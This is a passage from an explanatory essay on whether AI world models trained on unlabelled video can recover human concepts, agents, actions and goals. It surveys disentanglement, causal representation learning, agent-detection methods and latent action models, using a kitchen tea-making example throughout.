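The theorem applies to a learner that receives separate observations, has no other information, and must work for any process that might have generated them. It also assumes that the latent variables are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. They leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because the real world may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. The method would then succeed because the assumptions built into it happen to suit the data.

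Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from a mixture, had run into this problem much earlier. ICA can recover the sources if the mixture is linear and the sources aren't normally distributed, but if the mixture can be nonlinear, independence is far too weak a requirement to identify them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recall a result from 1999 that for any two observed variables, some function of both is independent of the first. If independence were the only test, the brightness of a single pixel could therefore count as one of the sources.

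### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. They ran six methods that push a variational autoencoder towards disentangled variables, each at six strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for every combination. A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. The images showed simple scenes, such as flat shapes, toys and cars, so the researchers knew the true factors and could score each model by six measures of disentanglement.

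On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and its strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with bad settings and a good seed often scored higher than a run with good settings and a bad seed.

A designer without labels would also have trouble finding the lucky run, because quantities that can be computed without labels, such as how accurately the model rebuilt the images, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. When the data set and the disentanglement measure stayed the same, settings that had scored well once did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 80.7% of trials with a new seed. When both changed, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance.

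The networks had only ten latent variables each, so the percentages are weak evidence about a large video model trained today. There is some evidence that large networks converge on similar representations. But the theorem applies to networks of any size, so if large ones do separate hands from kettles, something beyond accurate prediction must explain it.

### What a successful recovery would give

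Most results on recovering latent variables promise less than an exact copy. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the usual target as

*Z*ⱼ = *ψ*ⱼ(*Z*\*₍π(j)₎)

Here *Z*\* are the true variables and *Z* the learned ones, *π* shuffles their order, and each *ψ*ⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable, but their order and scales are unknown. A weaker result recovers only blocks of variables. For example, one block might contain everything about the hand and another everything about the kettle, with the variables still mixed inside each block.

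So even the best result of this kind wouldn't complete the grounding. It would exclude *S* and *D*, but we still wouldn't know which of the two remaining variables was the hand, or whether higher values meant left or right.

### Clocks, sounds and other side information

One way to do this is to give the learner an auxiliary variable, which is something else it can observe about each frame. Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest the time, earlier observations, a class label, or accompanying sound or text. The latent variables must be independent of one another once the auxiliary variable is known, but their distributions must change with it.

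The hand and kettle show why this works. Suppose the learner knows whether each frame comes from before or after eight o'clock. Before eight, both positions have a variance of 1. After eight, the person is in a hurry, and the variance of the hand's position rises to 4 while the kettle's stays at 1. The covariance of *S* and *D* is then (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, giving a correlation of −0.6. *H* and *K* are independent in both periods, but *S* and *D* are independent only in the first, so a learner that requires independence in each period can reject *S* and *D*.

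The clock alone wouldn't let the learner reject a network that used the recoded variables *S* and *D*, because that network would still predict every frame perfectly, before and after eight. The learner can reject it only by combining the clock with a condition that *S* and *D* violate.

The kind of change also matters. If the person only stood further to the right after eight, the average of *H* would shift but the covariance of *S* and *D* would stay at 0. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the rotation can't be excluded when the latent variables are normally distributed and only their averages change. When the variances change, their theorem excludes nonlinear recodings as well as rotations, but for two latent variables it requires at least three periods with sufficiently different variances. The more general theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 2*n* + 1 suitably different values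 of the auxiliary variable for *n* latent variables, which is 5 for two variables and 201 for a hundred.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with five latent variables and 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each. The recovered variables had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. Both this theorem and the one by Hyvärinen and colleagues assume unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither establishes how much data is enough in practice.

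A learner may also find a shortcut in its training task. Some methods train a network to identify which time segment an observation came from, in the hope that this will force it to separate the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues built data in which one observed variable revealed the segment, and a network trained this way classified the segments accurately without separating the sources. In a kitchen, the daylight on the counter might reveal the time just as easily.

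### Comparing two frames

Video offers another kind of information, because most things in a scene stay the same from one moment to the next. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) studied pairs of images in which only some factors had changed. They proved that a learner can recover the factors if it is told how many changed, even if it isn't told which ones.

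If only the hand moves between two frames, one true variable changes, but both *S* and *D* change. A learner that knows to expect one change can therefore reject *S* and *D*. Their algorithm compares the latent variables of the two images, treats those that differ least as unchanged, and forces them to share a value. It estimates the number of changes from the data. In tests with more than 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of photographs of a real robotic arm, this reliably produced disentangled variables without any labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already shown which guarantees follow from stronger hints, such as labels for a few factors, pairs known to match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by a given factor.

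The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that each of them sometimes changes while others stay fixed. Hands and kettles don't behave like that. A hand often moves without the kettle, but the kettle rarely moves without a hand. Consider a rival description of the scene that consists of the kettle's position and the gap between hand and kettle:

| Event | Hand | Kettle | Gap (hand minus kettle) |
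|---|---|---|---|
| The hand reaches 1 unit to the right | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The hand carries the kettle 1 unit to the right | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Carrying the kettle changes two variables if the model describes the scene by the positions of the hand and the kettle, but each event changes only one if it uses the kettle's position and the gap between the hand and the kettle. A learner that looked for the description with the fewest changes would choose the kettle and the gap. It would then have no single variable for the hand, which a designer needs to find the person's actions.

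Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) formalized a related idea in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. They assume that each latent variable depends on only a few earlier latent variables, or that each action directly affects only a few variables. The learner fits a model and a graph of these influences together, keeping the graph as sparse as it can. In their motivating example, the learner receives images of a tree, a robot and a ball, along with an agent's actions, and has to recover the three objects' positions.

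The theory also gives a condition on the true graph under which all the variables can be separated, and it predicts which mixtures will remain in other cases. Lachapelle and colleagues checked these predictions on synthetic data. The theory assumes that no latent variable affects another within the same time step, and a hand that lifts a kettle between two frames seems to break this assumption unless the camera is fast enough.

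Kitchen video comes without a log of the person's actions, so the designer can't use the actions to find the variables. The version of the theorem that relies on earlier latent variables works without recorded actions.

### Intervening on the scene

In the examples so far, the hand and the kettle have mostly been independent. Causal representation learning tries to recover latent variables that influence one another, along with the graph of those influences. Suppose the kettle tends to be near the hand, so that *K* = 0.8 × *H* + *N*, where *N* is an independent disturbance. A learner could describe the frames by *H* and *K*, with an arrow from hand to kettle, or by *H* and *N*, with no arrow. Here *N* is how far the kettle is from where one would expect it, given the hand's position. Both descriptions predict the same frames, and the second looks simpler.

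An experiment can distinguish the two descriptions. If someone puts the kettle in random places regardless of the hand, *K* becomes independent of *H*. But *N* = *K* − 0.8 × *H* now depends on *H*, so the description without an arrow no longer fits. Moving the kettle this way is a perfect intervention, which removes the influence of a variable's usual causes. A slippery counter that only made *N* more erratic would be an imperfect intervention, and both descriptions would still fit.

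von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved how many perfect interventions are enough when the learner knows neither the form of the influences nor which variable each experiment changed. With two variables, it needs ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each, provided that the distributions don't match by an unlikely coincidence. For larger numbers, two different perfect interventions on each variable are sufficient. A kitchen with 50 variables would thus call for 100 experiments, each on a single variable. The learner also has to know beforehand how many variables there are.

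Stronger assumptions reduce the number of interventions needed. If both the influences and the mixing are linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, and in the worst case it is also necessary, as *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) notes in its survey of these theorems. Recovering only the graph of influences also requires less. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, give conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough, even when the number of variables is unknown. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) notes that recovering the variables themselves tends to require stronger and less realistic assumptions than recovering the graph. The graph isn't enough for grounding, because a designer has to locate the hand in the model, not just learn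 that something moves something else.

A camera can't intervene on anything, so recent work that relies on naturally occurring changes is more relevant to the kitchen. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers the whole graph from data gathered under varied conditions, without restricting how the variables produce the observations. But each recovered variable may be mixed with some of its direct causes. If the hand moves the kettle, the variable for the kettle could also partly reflect the hand's position. *TRACE* (2026) treats time series whose dynamics differ from one setting to another. It recovers the variables except for their order and scale, and the unknown scale never reverses a variable's direction. It also replaces the usual abstract requirement of "sufficient variability" with a condition that can be checked.

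*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) covers hidden variables with a limited set of values, such as tea or coffee, and assumes that a sparse graph connects them to the observations. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) estimates the variables from limited, noisy data, but assumes that the researcher already knows the causal graph and the target of every intervention. In the kitchen, this would mean that much of the grounding was already done. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) summarizes the results on changing environments as holding only if the model restricts what can change.

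### A person made of molecules

All of these theorems assume that there is a true list of variables to recover. Lachapelle and colleagues call this assumption the basis of a mathematical definition of disentanglement. A programmer writes the list for an artificial data set, but nobody has written one for a real kitchen. The position of the hand and the gap between hand and kettle are both facts about the scene, and which one people prefer depends on what they want to do with the description.

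A model can predict a person's behaviour well without representing human concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with the extreme case of a model that simulates every molecule of a person. It correctly predicts that the person will walk into the kitchen, take the tea from the shelf and fill the kettle, and also what they would do if the tea had run out. But its variables are the positions and velocities of molecules, and none of them represents what the person wants. Further training wouldn't add such a variable, because the predictions have no errors left to correct.

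Recovering the "true" variables wouldn't help either, because the true variables in this model are the molecules. The designer could run the simulation thousands of times with different drinks on the counter and record what the simulated person chose. That would produce a complete account of the person's behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to that account too.

No real network could simulate a person this way, because it has far too few variables. It has to summarise, and a summary such as "a person is making tea" predicts a great deal using few variables. This is a reason to expect some variables to represent large-scale things like people and kettles. It is a weaker reason to expect a variable for a preference, because "tea on most mornings" may predict the video just as well without distinguishing liking tea from drinking it out of habit.

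### Absent, spread out or unnamed

A designer who can't find a concept in a trained model may be in any of three situations. To find out which, they can measure the concept in a sample of frames, for example by marking the hand's position, and then try to predict those measurements from the model's variables on held-out frames.

| Situation | What the test finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | Neither single variables nor simple combinations predict it | Change the data or the training, or build the concept on top of the model |
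| It is spread over many variables | A combination predicts it, but no single variable does | Find the combination, or retrain with information that separates the variables |
| One variable represents it, but nobody has named it | A single variable predicts it | Label the variable and work out its scale |

A concept can be missing from the model for two reasons. The camera may not have recorded the relevant information. For example, an overhead video can't show whether the tea is decaffeinated, so the designer would have to add another source, such as a photograph of the packet. Or the information may be there but nothing summarises it, as in the molecular model. The designer would then have to train another component to compute the summary, using examples of the right answer.

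If the concept is spread across several variables, a few examples may be enough to recover it. Suppose the designer knows that the hand's position is some weighted sum of *S* and *D*. In one frame the hand is at 1 and the kettle at 0, so *S* = 0.71 and *D* = −0.71. In another the hand is at 0 and the kettle at 1, so both are 0.71. The only weights that give the right hand position in both frames are 0.71 for *S* and −0.71 for *D*, so the designer can now calculate the hand's position from *S* and *D*. A nonlinear mixture would take more examples.

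Naming a variable that is already separate takes even less information. Choosing one variable out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and matching ten variables to ten names takes about 22. The designer still needs a few measurements to learn the variable's scale, because a goal such as "fill the cup to 80%" is useless without knowing which value corresponds to 80%.

The test can give a misleading result. A powerful enough program, trained on enough labelled frames, could work out the hand's position from raw pixels, so its success with the model's variables wouldn't show that the model had separated the hand from the rest of the scene. This is a familiar worry in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network represent, and it is why the table refers to simple combinations. The labelled frames also have to include the cases that matter, such as mornings when a guest borrows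 the blue dressing gown.

Anyone with a ruler can supply the measurements for the hand, but nobody can measure how much a person wants tea in that way. The designer would again have to infer it from what the person says and does.

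## Can a program find people and their actions in unlabelled data?

A designer can label the person in some frames and train a program to find the person in the rest. But the result depends on which frames the designer chose, and someone has to label frames again for each new thing the program should recognise. Some researchers have therefore looked for a definition that a program could apply to any learned model without labels. Nobody has a formal definition of a person, so they have tried to define an agent, which is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of goals. A list of the agents in the kitchen would include the person and possibly other things.

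Defining an agent as anything that maximises something would be too broad to be useful. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that one can model any behaviour as maximising some expected utility. (A utility function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each outcome.) For example, a teaspoon that slides off the counter maximises the function that gives 1 to falling exactly as it fell and 0 to everything else, so this definition would count the teaspoon as an agent.

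### Predicting by goal or by rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's parts. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what is rational given them. People find the physical stance more helpful for a falling stone and the intentional stance more helpful for an animal.

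Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this distinction into a calculation. Their program takes a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually picks one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

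P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and *D* is the same average over all the device descriptions. Among a very large number of rules, one will usually fit the behaviour perfectly, but it has so little weight in the average that a perfect fit isn't enough.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid where a triangle moves among walls and four balloons. They considered only goals of reaching one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and what was in the square ahead. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of *D* and *A*, so a lower score means a better prediction.

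| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Less than one in 100 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 99.999% |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 100% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

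In the fourth case, the program allowed for a change of goal along the way. If it hadn't, the agent score would have been 92.1 and the triangle would have counted as a device. A program watching a kitchen would also need to allow for changes of goal, because a person making tea goes to the kettle, then to the tin, then to the fridge.

The calculation gives no clear answer for a thermostat, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The answer also depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues intended. An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device that contains a planning program, with a fixed amount of added complexity, so it would have less need to describe agents by their goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

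Such a program also has trouble with very simple behaviour. If the record shows only "tea" or "coffee" for each morning, "makes tea" is as short a description as "wants tea", and the program cannot tell the person from a tea machine on a timer. A video gives more evidence, because a person who wants tea will walk round a chair that is in the way.

But the calculation assumes that someone has already identified the system and decided which quantities are its inputs and outputs, so it can't start from a video. In a learned model with 1,000 variables, a program would have to guess which ones make up an agent. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, and for each choice the program would have to work out the best actions for every goal on its list.

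### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper gives the contrasting example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A test that considers only actual behaviour might count the rock as an agent because it reduces the flow perfectly, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

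Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and on the other side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with a probability of 0.30. An experimenter changes one part of the set-up at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse switches to choosing left. It also does so if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. These responses identify the choice of direction as a decision.

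To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter cuts links between causes and effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this set-up, yet the mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location, so the procedure marks getting the cheese as the goal. If the mouse's choice no longer has any effect, the mouse stops responding to changes in both the ice and the cheese's location.

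Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure finds every decision and goal, and no false ones. One assumption is that agents always choose what is best for their goals, taking account of each change the experimenter makes. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. They demonstrate the procedure on worked examples rather than on data from a real system.

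In the kitchen, the test could show whether the person wants tea or wants the red tin to be open. Suppose someone swaps the contents of the two tins and tells the person. If they want tea, they will now open the other tin, but if they want the red tin to be open, they will still open the red one.

A camera can't swap the tins, though. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of when observation alone would be enough to future work. A long recording may contain accidental experiments, such as a morning after someone bought new tins. A designer could also swap the tins inside the world model and see what it predicts. But a model trained only on mornings when tea was in the red tin might predict that the person opens the red tin even after the swap, so the test would give the wrong goal.

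The test also gives different answers depending on what is included in the system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so by this test it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an insight about where the goals of simple systems come from. It also means that the designer of a program that has to find a person must specify the boundary of the system.

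The model's level of detail matters in a similar way. One of their examples is a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another scores them. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. A detailed model of a person might likewise contain several agents, and a coarse model of the street might treat a household, or the firm that sells the tea, as a single agent.

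The result can also be wrong when two agents want the same thing. In an assistance game, for example, the procedure assigns all of the person's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. A robot that relied on this result might treat its own choices as evidence of what the person wants.

Missing variables cause further errors. If the model has no variable for the real goal, the procedure labels the goal's causes as goals instead. For example, in a model with no variable for tea in the cup, it could label the open tin as the goal. If the model has no variable for the decision, the procedure labels the decision's effects as decisions.

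The basic version of the procedure is also slow. It examines each pair of variables while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for every combination of the others' values. Each variable in the scene also has a partner variable that describes how it responds to its causes. For example, the slipperiness of the ice describes how the mouse's position responds. With ten variables and their ten partners, each with only two settings, the procedure could require 100 million comparisons. Faster methods exist, but they usually need more assumptions.

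### Searching a world model for its operator

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, which three participants in a 2022 research training programme wrote, describes a complete system built around a search for agents. It simplifies PreDCA, a more rigorous proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. The system would work as follows:

1. Training produces a world model that predicts observations.
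2. An "Agentometer" looks for agents in the model, and a classifier picks out the operator, the person whom the machine is to serve. Together they estimate the operator's policy.
3. A "Utiliscope" works out which utility functions the operator might have.
4. A planning program searches for actions that score highly on those functions.

The Utiliscope measures how competent a policy *π* is at achieving a utility function *U*:

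*g*(*π* | *U*) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as *π* by the standard of *U*)

If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well at getting tea as the person does, then *g* is 10. The probability of a utility function also depends on its complexity *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

P(*U*) ∝ 2^(*g*(*π* | *U*) − *K*(*U*))

This avoids part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The hypothesis that the person wants to avoid tea but chooses badly is about as complex as the hypothesis that they want tea. But nearly every random policy would avoid tea at least as well as the person does, so *g* is close to 0 and the first hypothesis is about 1,000 times less probable than the second. This works only because the formula assumes that the operator is competent.

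The formula does less to exclude a function that rewards the person for doing exactly what they do. That function is long, but its *g* is also high because hardly any random policy would score as well on it. *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that beyond a certain level, a higher *g* should make a function less probable, because people aren't perfect agents.

The complexity term depends on the model's variables. Suppose one random policy in 64 would do as well as the person at opening the red tin, so *g* is 6 for that goal. If that goal's function takes 20 bits to write in the model's variables and the function for tea takes 25, the exponents are −14 and −15, so the open tin is twice as probable as the tea. The proposal acknowledges that a simplicity rule could favour strange goals in this way if the model's ontology differs from ours.

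The Agentometer might also find chess programs, evolution or thermometers that score higher than the operator and have simpler goals. The classifier would have to reject these reliably. PreDCA makes the classifier's task easier by also looking for agents that helped create the AI.

So far, the Utiliscope exists only as a toy version, with short lists of possible policies, environments and utility functions, and with the boundary between the agent and its surroundings given in advance. Its developers say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running inside a neural network. Kosoy's theory offers a theoretical answer: roughly, a program counts as running if the machine's beliefs about the physical world would rule out the program having a different output. The shortest program for a utility function cannot be computed in general, so any real Utiliscope would have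 to approximate it.

A reader of the post asked why a designer who could already find agents in the model would need so much mathematics to pick out the operator, when they could show the machine footage of the operator and see which set of preferences became active. This might work, but the active set could belong to a guest wearing the same blue dressing gown as the operator. The method also requires a working Agentometer, which nobody has. For now, a ready-made detector of human bodies would be a more practical way to find the operator, much as animals may have inborn detectors for faces and movement. However, training such a detector requires labelled images.

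### A code for the change between two frames

All three methods need to know what the agent did. But as *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes, videos often don't specify which action caused what they show. A latent action model tries to recover the missing actions from the frames. It has two networks, which training adjusts together:

1. The encoder receives two consecutive frames, *o*ₜ and *o*ₜ₊₁, and outputs a short code *z*ₜ, the latent action.
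2. The decoder receives only the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
3. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real second frame and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

The code has to be small. If it could hold a whole picture, the encoder could copy the second frame into it and the decoder could copy the frame back out. A small code forces the encoder to leave out whatever the decoder can get from the first frame, such as the colour of the walls, and keep only what has changed.

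In a simple video game, the character might only be able to move left, move right, jump or stand still, while nothing else moves. Four codes are then enough to predict every frame of a recording, so each action is likely to get its own code. The codes have no names, but a few seconds of play with the button presses recorded would show which action each code stands for.

In 2019, Edwards and colleagues proposed recovering latent actions and had limited success on simple problems. In 2023, Schmidt and Jiang simplified the method in LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which did well on a difficult set of games with procedurally generated levels. In 2024, Bruce and colleagues presented Genie, which applied the idea to a much larger model trained on video games. Both systems learned codes that came close to the real set of actions under some conditions.

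Researchers usually use such a model in three stages. First, they train the encoder and decoder on unlabelled video. Then they train a policy to imitate the codes. Finally, they use a small labelled set to learn which real action each code corresponds to.

A kitchen is a harder case because some of the movement in it isn't caused by people. Suppose the code can hold a single number, and two independent changes affect the picture. The hand's movements contribute a variance of 1, and a curtain in the breeze contributes 4. Encoding the hand leaves an error of 4 and encoding the curtain leaves an error of 1, so training will produce a code for the curtain. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) cites earlier work that also concluded that these models may encode irrelevant changes rather than actions when the irrelevant changes have the larger variance.

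### What distractors do, and what labels repair

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how serious this problem is. They collected 5,000 recordings of each of four simulated bodies (a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid) running, hopping or walking. They made one version with a still background and another in which one of 60 videos played behind the body, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They chose the second version's setting because it was the hardest in which a program that imitated the true actions could still match the expert.

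They first tested whether the codes contained the true actions, using a linear probe, which predicts the actions as a weighted sum of the numbers in the code. They then tested whether an agent trained on the codes could control the body after seeing between 2 and 128 labelled recordings. A score of 1 meant the agent did as well as an imitator that had labels for all 5,000 recordings.

LAPO's codes were poor when there were distractors. LAPO restricts each code to a limited set of values, and removing this restriction helped a lot when the background was still but hardly at all when it moved. Nikulin and colleagues found no sign that the encoder was copying the next frame. They think a tight limit on the code can make the codes worse, because background motion may explain more of the change between frames than the action does.

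Their improved version, LAOM, produced codes that were eight times as good by the probe's measure. One change, giving the encoder frames up to ten steps apart, doubled the quality. Another, enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, multiplied it by a further 2.5. A code that large can describe everything that changes, including the action, but it no longer separates the action from the rest. LAOM's agents performed up to twice as well as LAPO's, but only slightly better than a program that ignored the unlabelled video and imitated the few labelled recordings.

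The largest gain came from using the same labels earlier. When Nikulin and colleagues used the 128 labelled recordings, about 2.5% of the data, to train the encoder as well as to interpret its codes afterwards, performance rose more than fourfold on average, to 0.44. Training the encoder with labels also made small codes usable. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with this training and by 63% without it.

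This is good evidence that a few labels can direct a model to the right kind of change, but weaker evidence that this would work for the kitchen videos. Even with the labels, the model reached less than half of the possible performance. When the unlabelled recordings showed the other three bodies, the labels still improved the codes, but the result was no better than imitating the labelled recordings alone. Nikulin and colleagues also used the true actions to tune their settings, because they wanted to find out how well each method could do at best. Their labels came from a simulator, which records exactly what signal each joint received. Labelling 2.5% of a year of kitchen videos would mean labelling nine mornings, and someone would have to decide what to write down for each moment.

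Some recent work tries to avoid these labels. A system called LAOF uses optical flow, a measure of how each patch of the picture moves. *Segment to Focus* (2026) divides the scene into a part that the agent controls and a part that changes for other reasons, and requires the code to describe only the first. It aims to do this without any action labels while training the encoder. But this definition doesn't specify who counts as the agent, so when a guest walks into the kitchen, the guest's movements could belong to either part, depending on whose actions the designer wants.

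An older approach starts with the labels. In Video PreTraining (2022), Baker and colleagues trained a network on a small labelled set to identify the action taken between frames, then used it to label a much larger collection of videos of people playing Minecraft. An agent trained on these videos was very successful. People decide in advance what counts as an action, and training doesn't reward the network for tracking background motion, because that doesn't help it predict the labels. Nikulin and colleagues found that such a network ignored the background almost completely, while their own models kept a lot of it.

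The older approach is weaker because its network learns only from the small labelled set. On background videos it had never seen, it predicted actions less accurately than LAOM with labels, which also learned from all the unlabelled recordings. Labelled recordings from one week in July may not prepare a network for a kitchen in December with the lamps on. Minecraft also has a fixed set of keys and mouse movements that a computer can log, but a kitchen has no equivalent.

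### Actions in ordinary video

Most of this research used games, simulators or robots on a plain background. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead trained latent action models on a large collection of YouTube videos. They note that what counts as an action is less clear in these videos, which include people dancing, cars driving into view and fingers forming chords on a guitar. The latent actions can also encode the movement of leaves on a tree.

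The researchers compared three ways of keeping the code small: allowing only a fixed set of codes, pushing most of the numbers towards zero, and adding noise. The fixed set did worst. When a man walked into a room, it produced something like a moving blob, while the other two captured him entering and moving about. None of the models had just copied the next frame into the code. When the researchers spliced two unrelated videos together, the prediction error at the cut was 2.0 to 2.5 times the usual level, whereas a copied frame would have caused no increase. *CLAW* (2026) also uses a code of continuous numbers, and trains its encoder together with the world model.

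The bigger concern for grounding is what these codes describe. Garrido and colleagues applied the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball. In the predicted video, the ball stopped and moved left. In another test, they applied a walking code to a video of two people, and only the person standing where the walker had been began to move. The code seems to mean roughly "whatever is in this part of the picture moves left". The videos have no body in common, so the model encodes movement relative to the camera.

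In the kitchen, such a code would record that something near the kettle moved towards the shelf. The code would be the same for the person, a guest in the same place or a cat of the right size. A designer would also need a separate way to find the person, and can't use the agent tests for this because they require the actions as input. A program might avoid this circularity by guessing both the person and the actions and keeping the combination that predicts best, but none of these works does this.

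The codes are nevertheless useful for control. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to convert a robot arm's known commands into codes, then used the world model to plan movements to a target position. It did about as well as a similar model trained on labelled robot data, though worse than the best specialised one. The small network also needed the earlier frames as input, because the right code for a command depends on where the camera is. Given only the commands, it learned to output a code that produced no movement. Learning the conversion again required recordings with known actions, which are available for robots but not for people making tea.

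### From movements to choices

Even a perfect record of movements would not show what was chosen. The camera shows where the mouse on the ice ended up, but not which way it tried to go. A mouse that always tries to go right, but slips left a quarter of the time, leaves the same record as a mouse on dry ground that chooses left a quarter of the time. If a model had no variable for the attempt, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would also label the movement itself as the decision, including the slips.

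What happens next often helps people tell an accident from a deliberate act. Someone who knocks over a cup by accident usually grabs for it or fetches a cloth. But to use this clue, a program has to recognise that the person is trying to undo what happened, which requires some idea of what they wanted.

A reflex is easier to detect in principle, because it doesn't adapt. Someone who flinches when the toaster pops will keep flinching even if they know it achieves nothing. Habits fall between reflexes and choices because they adapt slowly. On the first morning after someone swaps the tins, a sleepy person may open the red one and find coffee, but by the end of the week they will probably open the other. Whether reaching for the tin counts as a choice therefore depends on whether the test lasts a day or a week, just as the thermostat's status depends on whether the test includes its designers.

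Another difficulty is that every action has many correct descriptions. Garrido and colleagues' models process four frames a second, so four minutes of making tea would become 960 codes. The same four minutes could appear in the record in any of these ways:

| Description | What else the person could have done | What the choice might show |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a hand to the left | Moved it elsewhere or kept it still | Very little on its own |
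| Lifted the kettle | Left it where it was | That they had a use for hot water |
| Made tea | Made coffee, or nothing | That they like tea |
| Welcomed a guest | Carried on reading | That they want the guest to feel at home |

Describing an action at the wrong level can distort the inferred goal as much as misreading the action. If a coffee-drinking guest comes one morning in four, and the person makes coffee on those mornings and tea on 88% of the others, an accurate record shows tea on only 66% of all mornings. A program that reads each entry as the person's own taste would underestimate how much they like tea.

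Orseau and colleagues' comparison suggests one way to choose a level of description. Their program's score drops each time its explanation includes a change of goal. Treating a trip to the kettle, then the tin, then the fridge as three goals requires two changes, while "making tea" explains all three trips with one goal. The higher-level description scores better if the penalty for describing that goal is smaller than the penalty for the changes it avoids. But the goal has to be on the program's list, and the goals on theirs were four balloons. The method also would not distinguish making tea from welcoming a guest if every guest in the recordings drank tea. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables but no procedure, and they warn that the level of detail may determine whether their method finds an agent at all.

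The program also needs a list of what else the person could have done. A latent action model doesn't provide a reliable one, because its decoder can take the current frame with any code and predict what would follow. A model that can make a ball walk to the left will also predict movements that no one in the kitchen could make. When the person is choosing between drinks, their movements don't reveal the options, which depend on what is in the tins and on what the person knows. For example, a full packet of coffee behind the flour wasn't really an option for someone who had forgotten it was there.

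## How does the human brain connect inborn drives to learned concepts?

People recognise other people from infancy, and they come to care how others feel. If Steven Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, the concepts they use to do this are as unlabelled as the variables of a video model. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks Byrnes is stupid. The remark bothers him immediately, but the parts of his brain that produce this reaction contain no information about Rita or politics.

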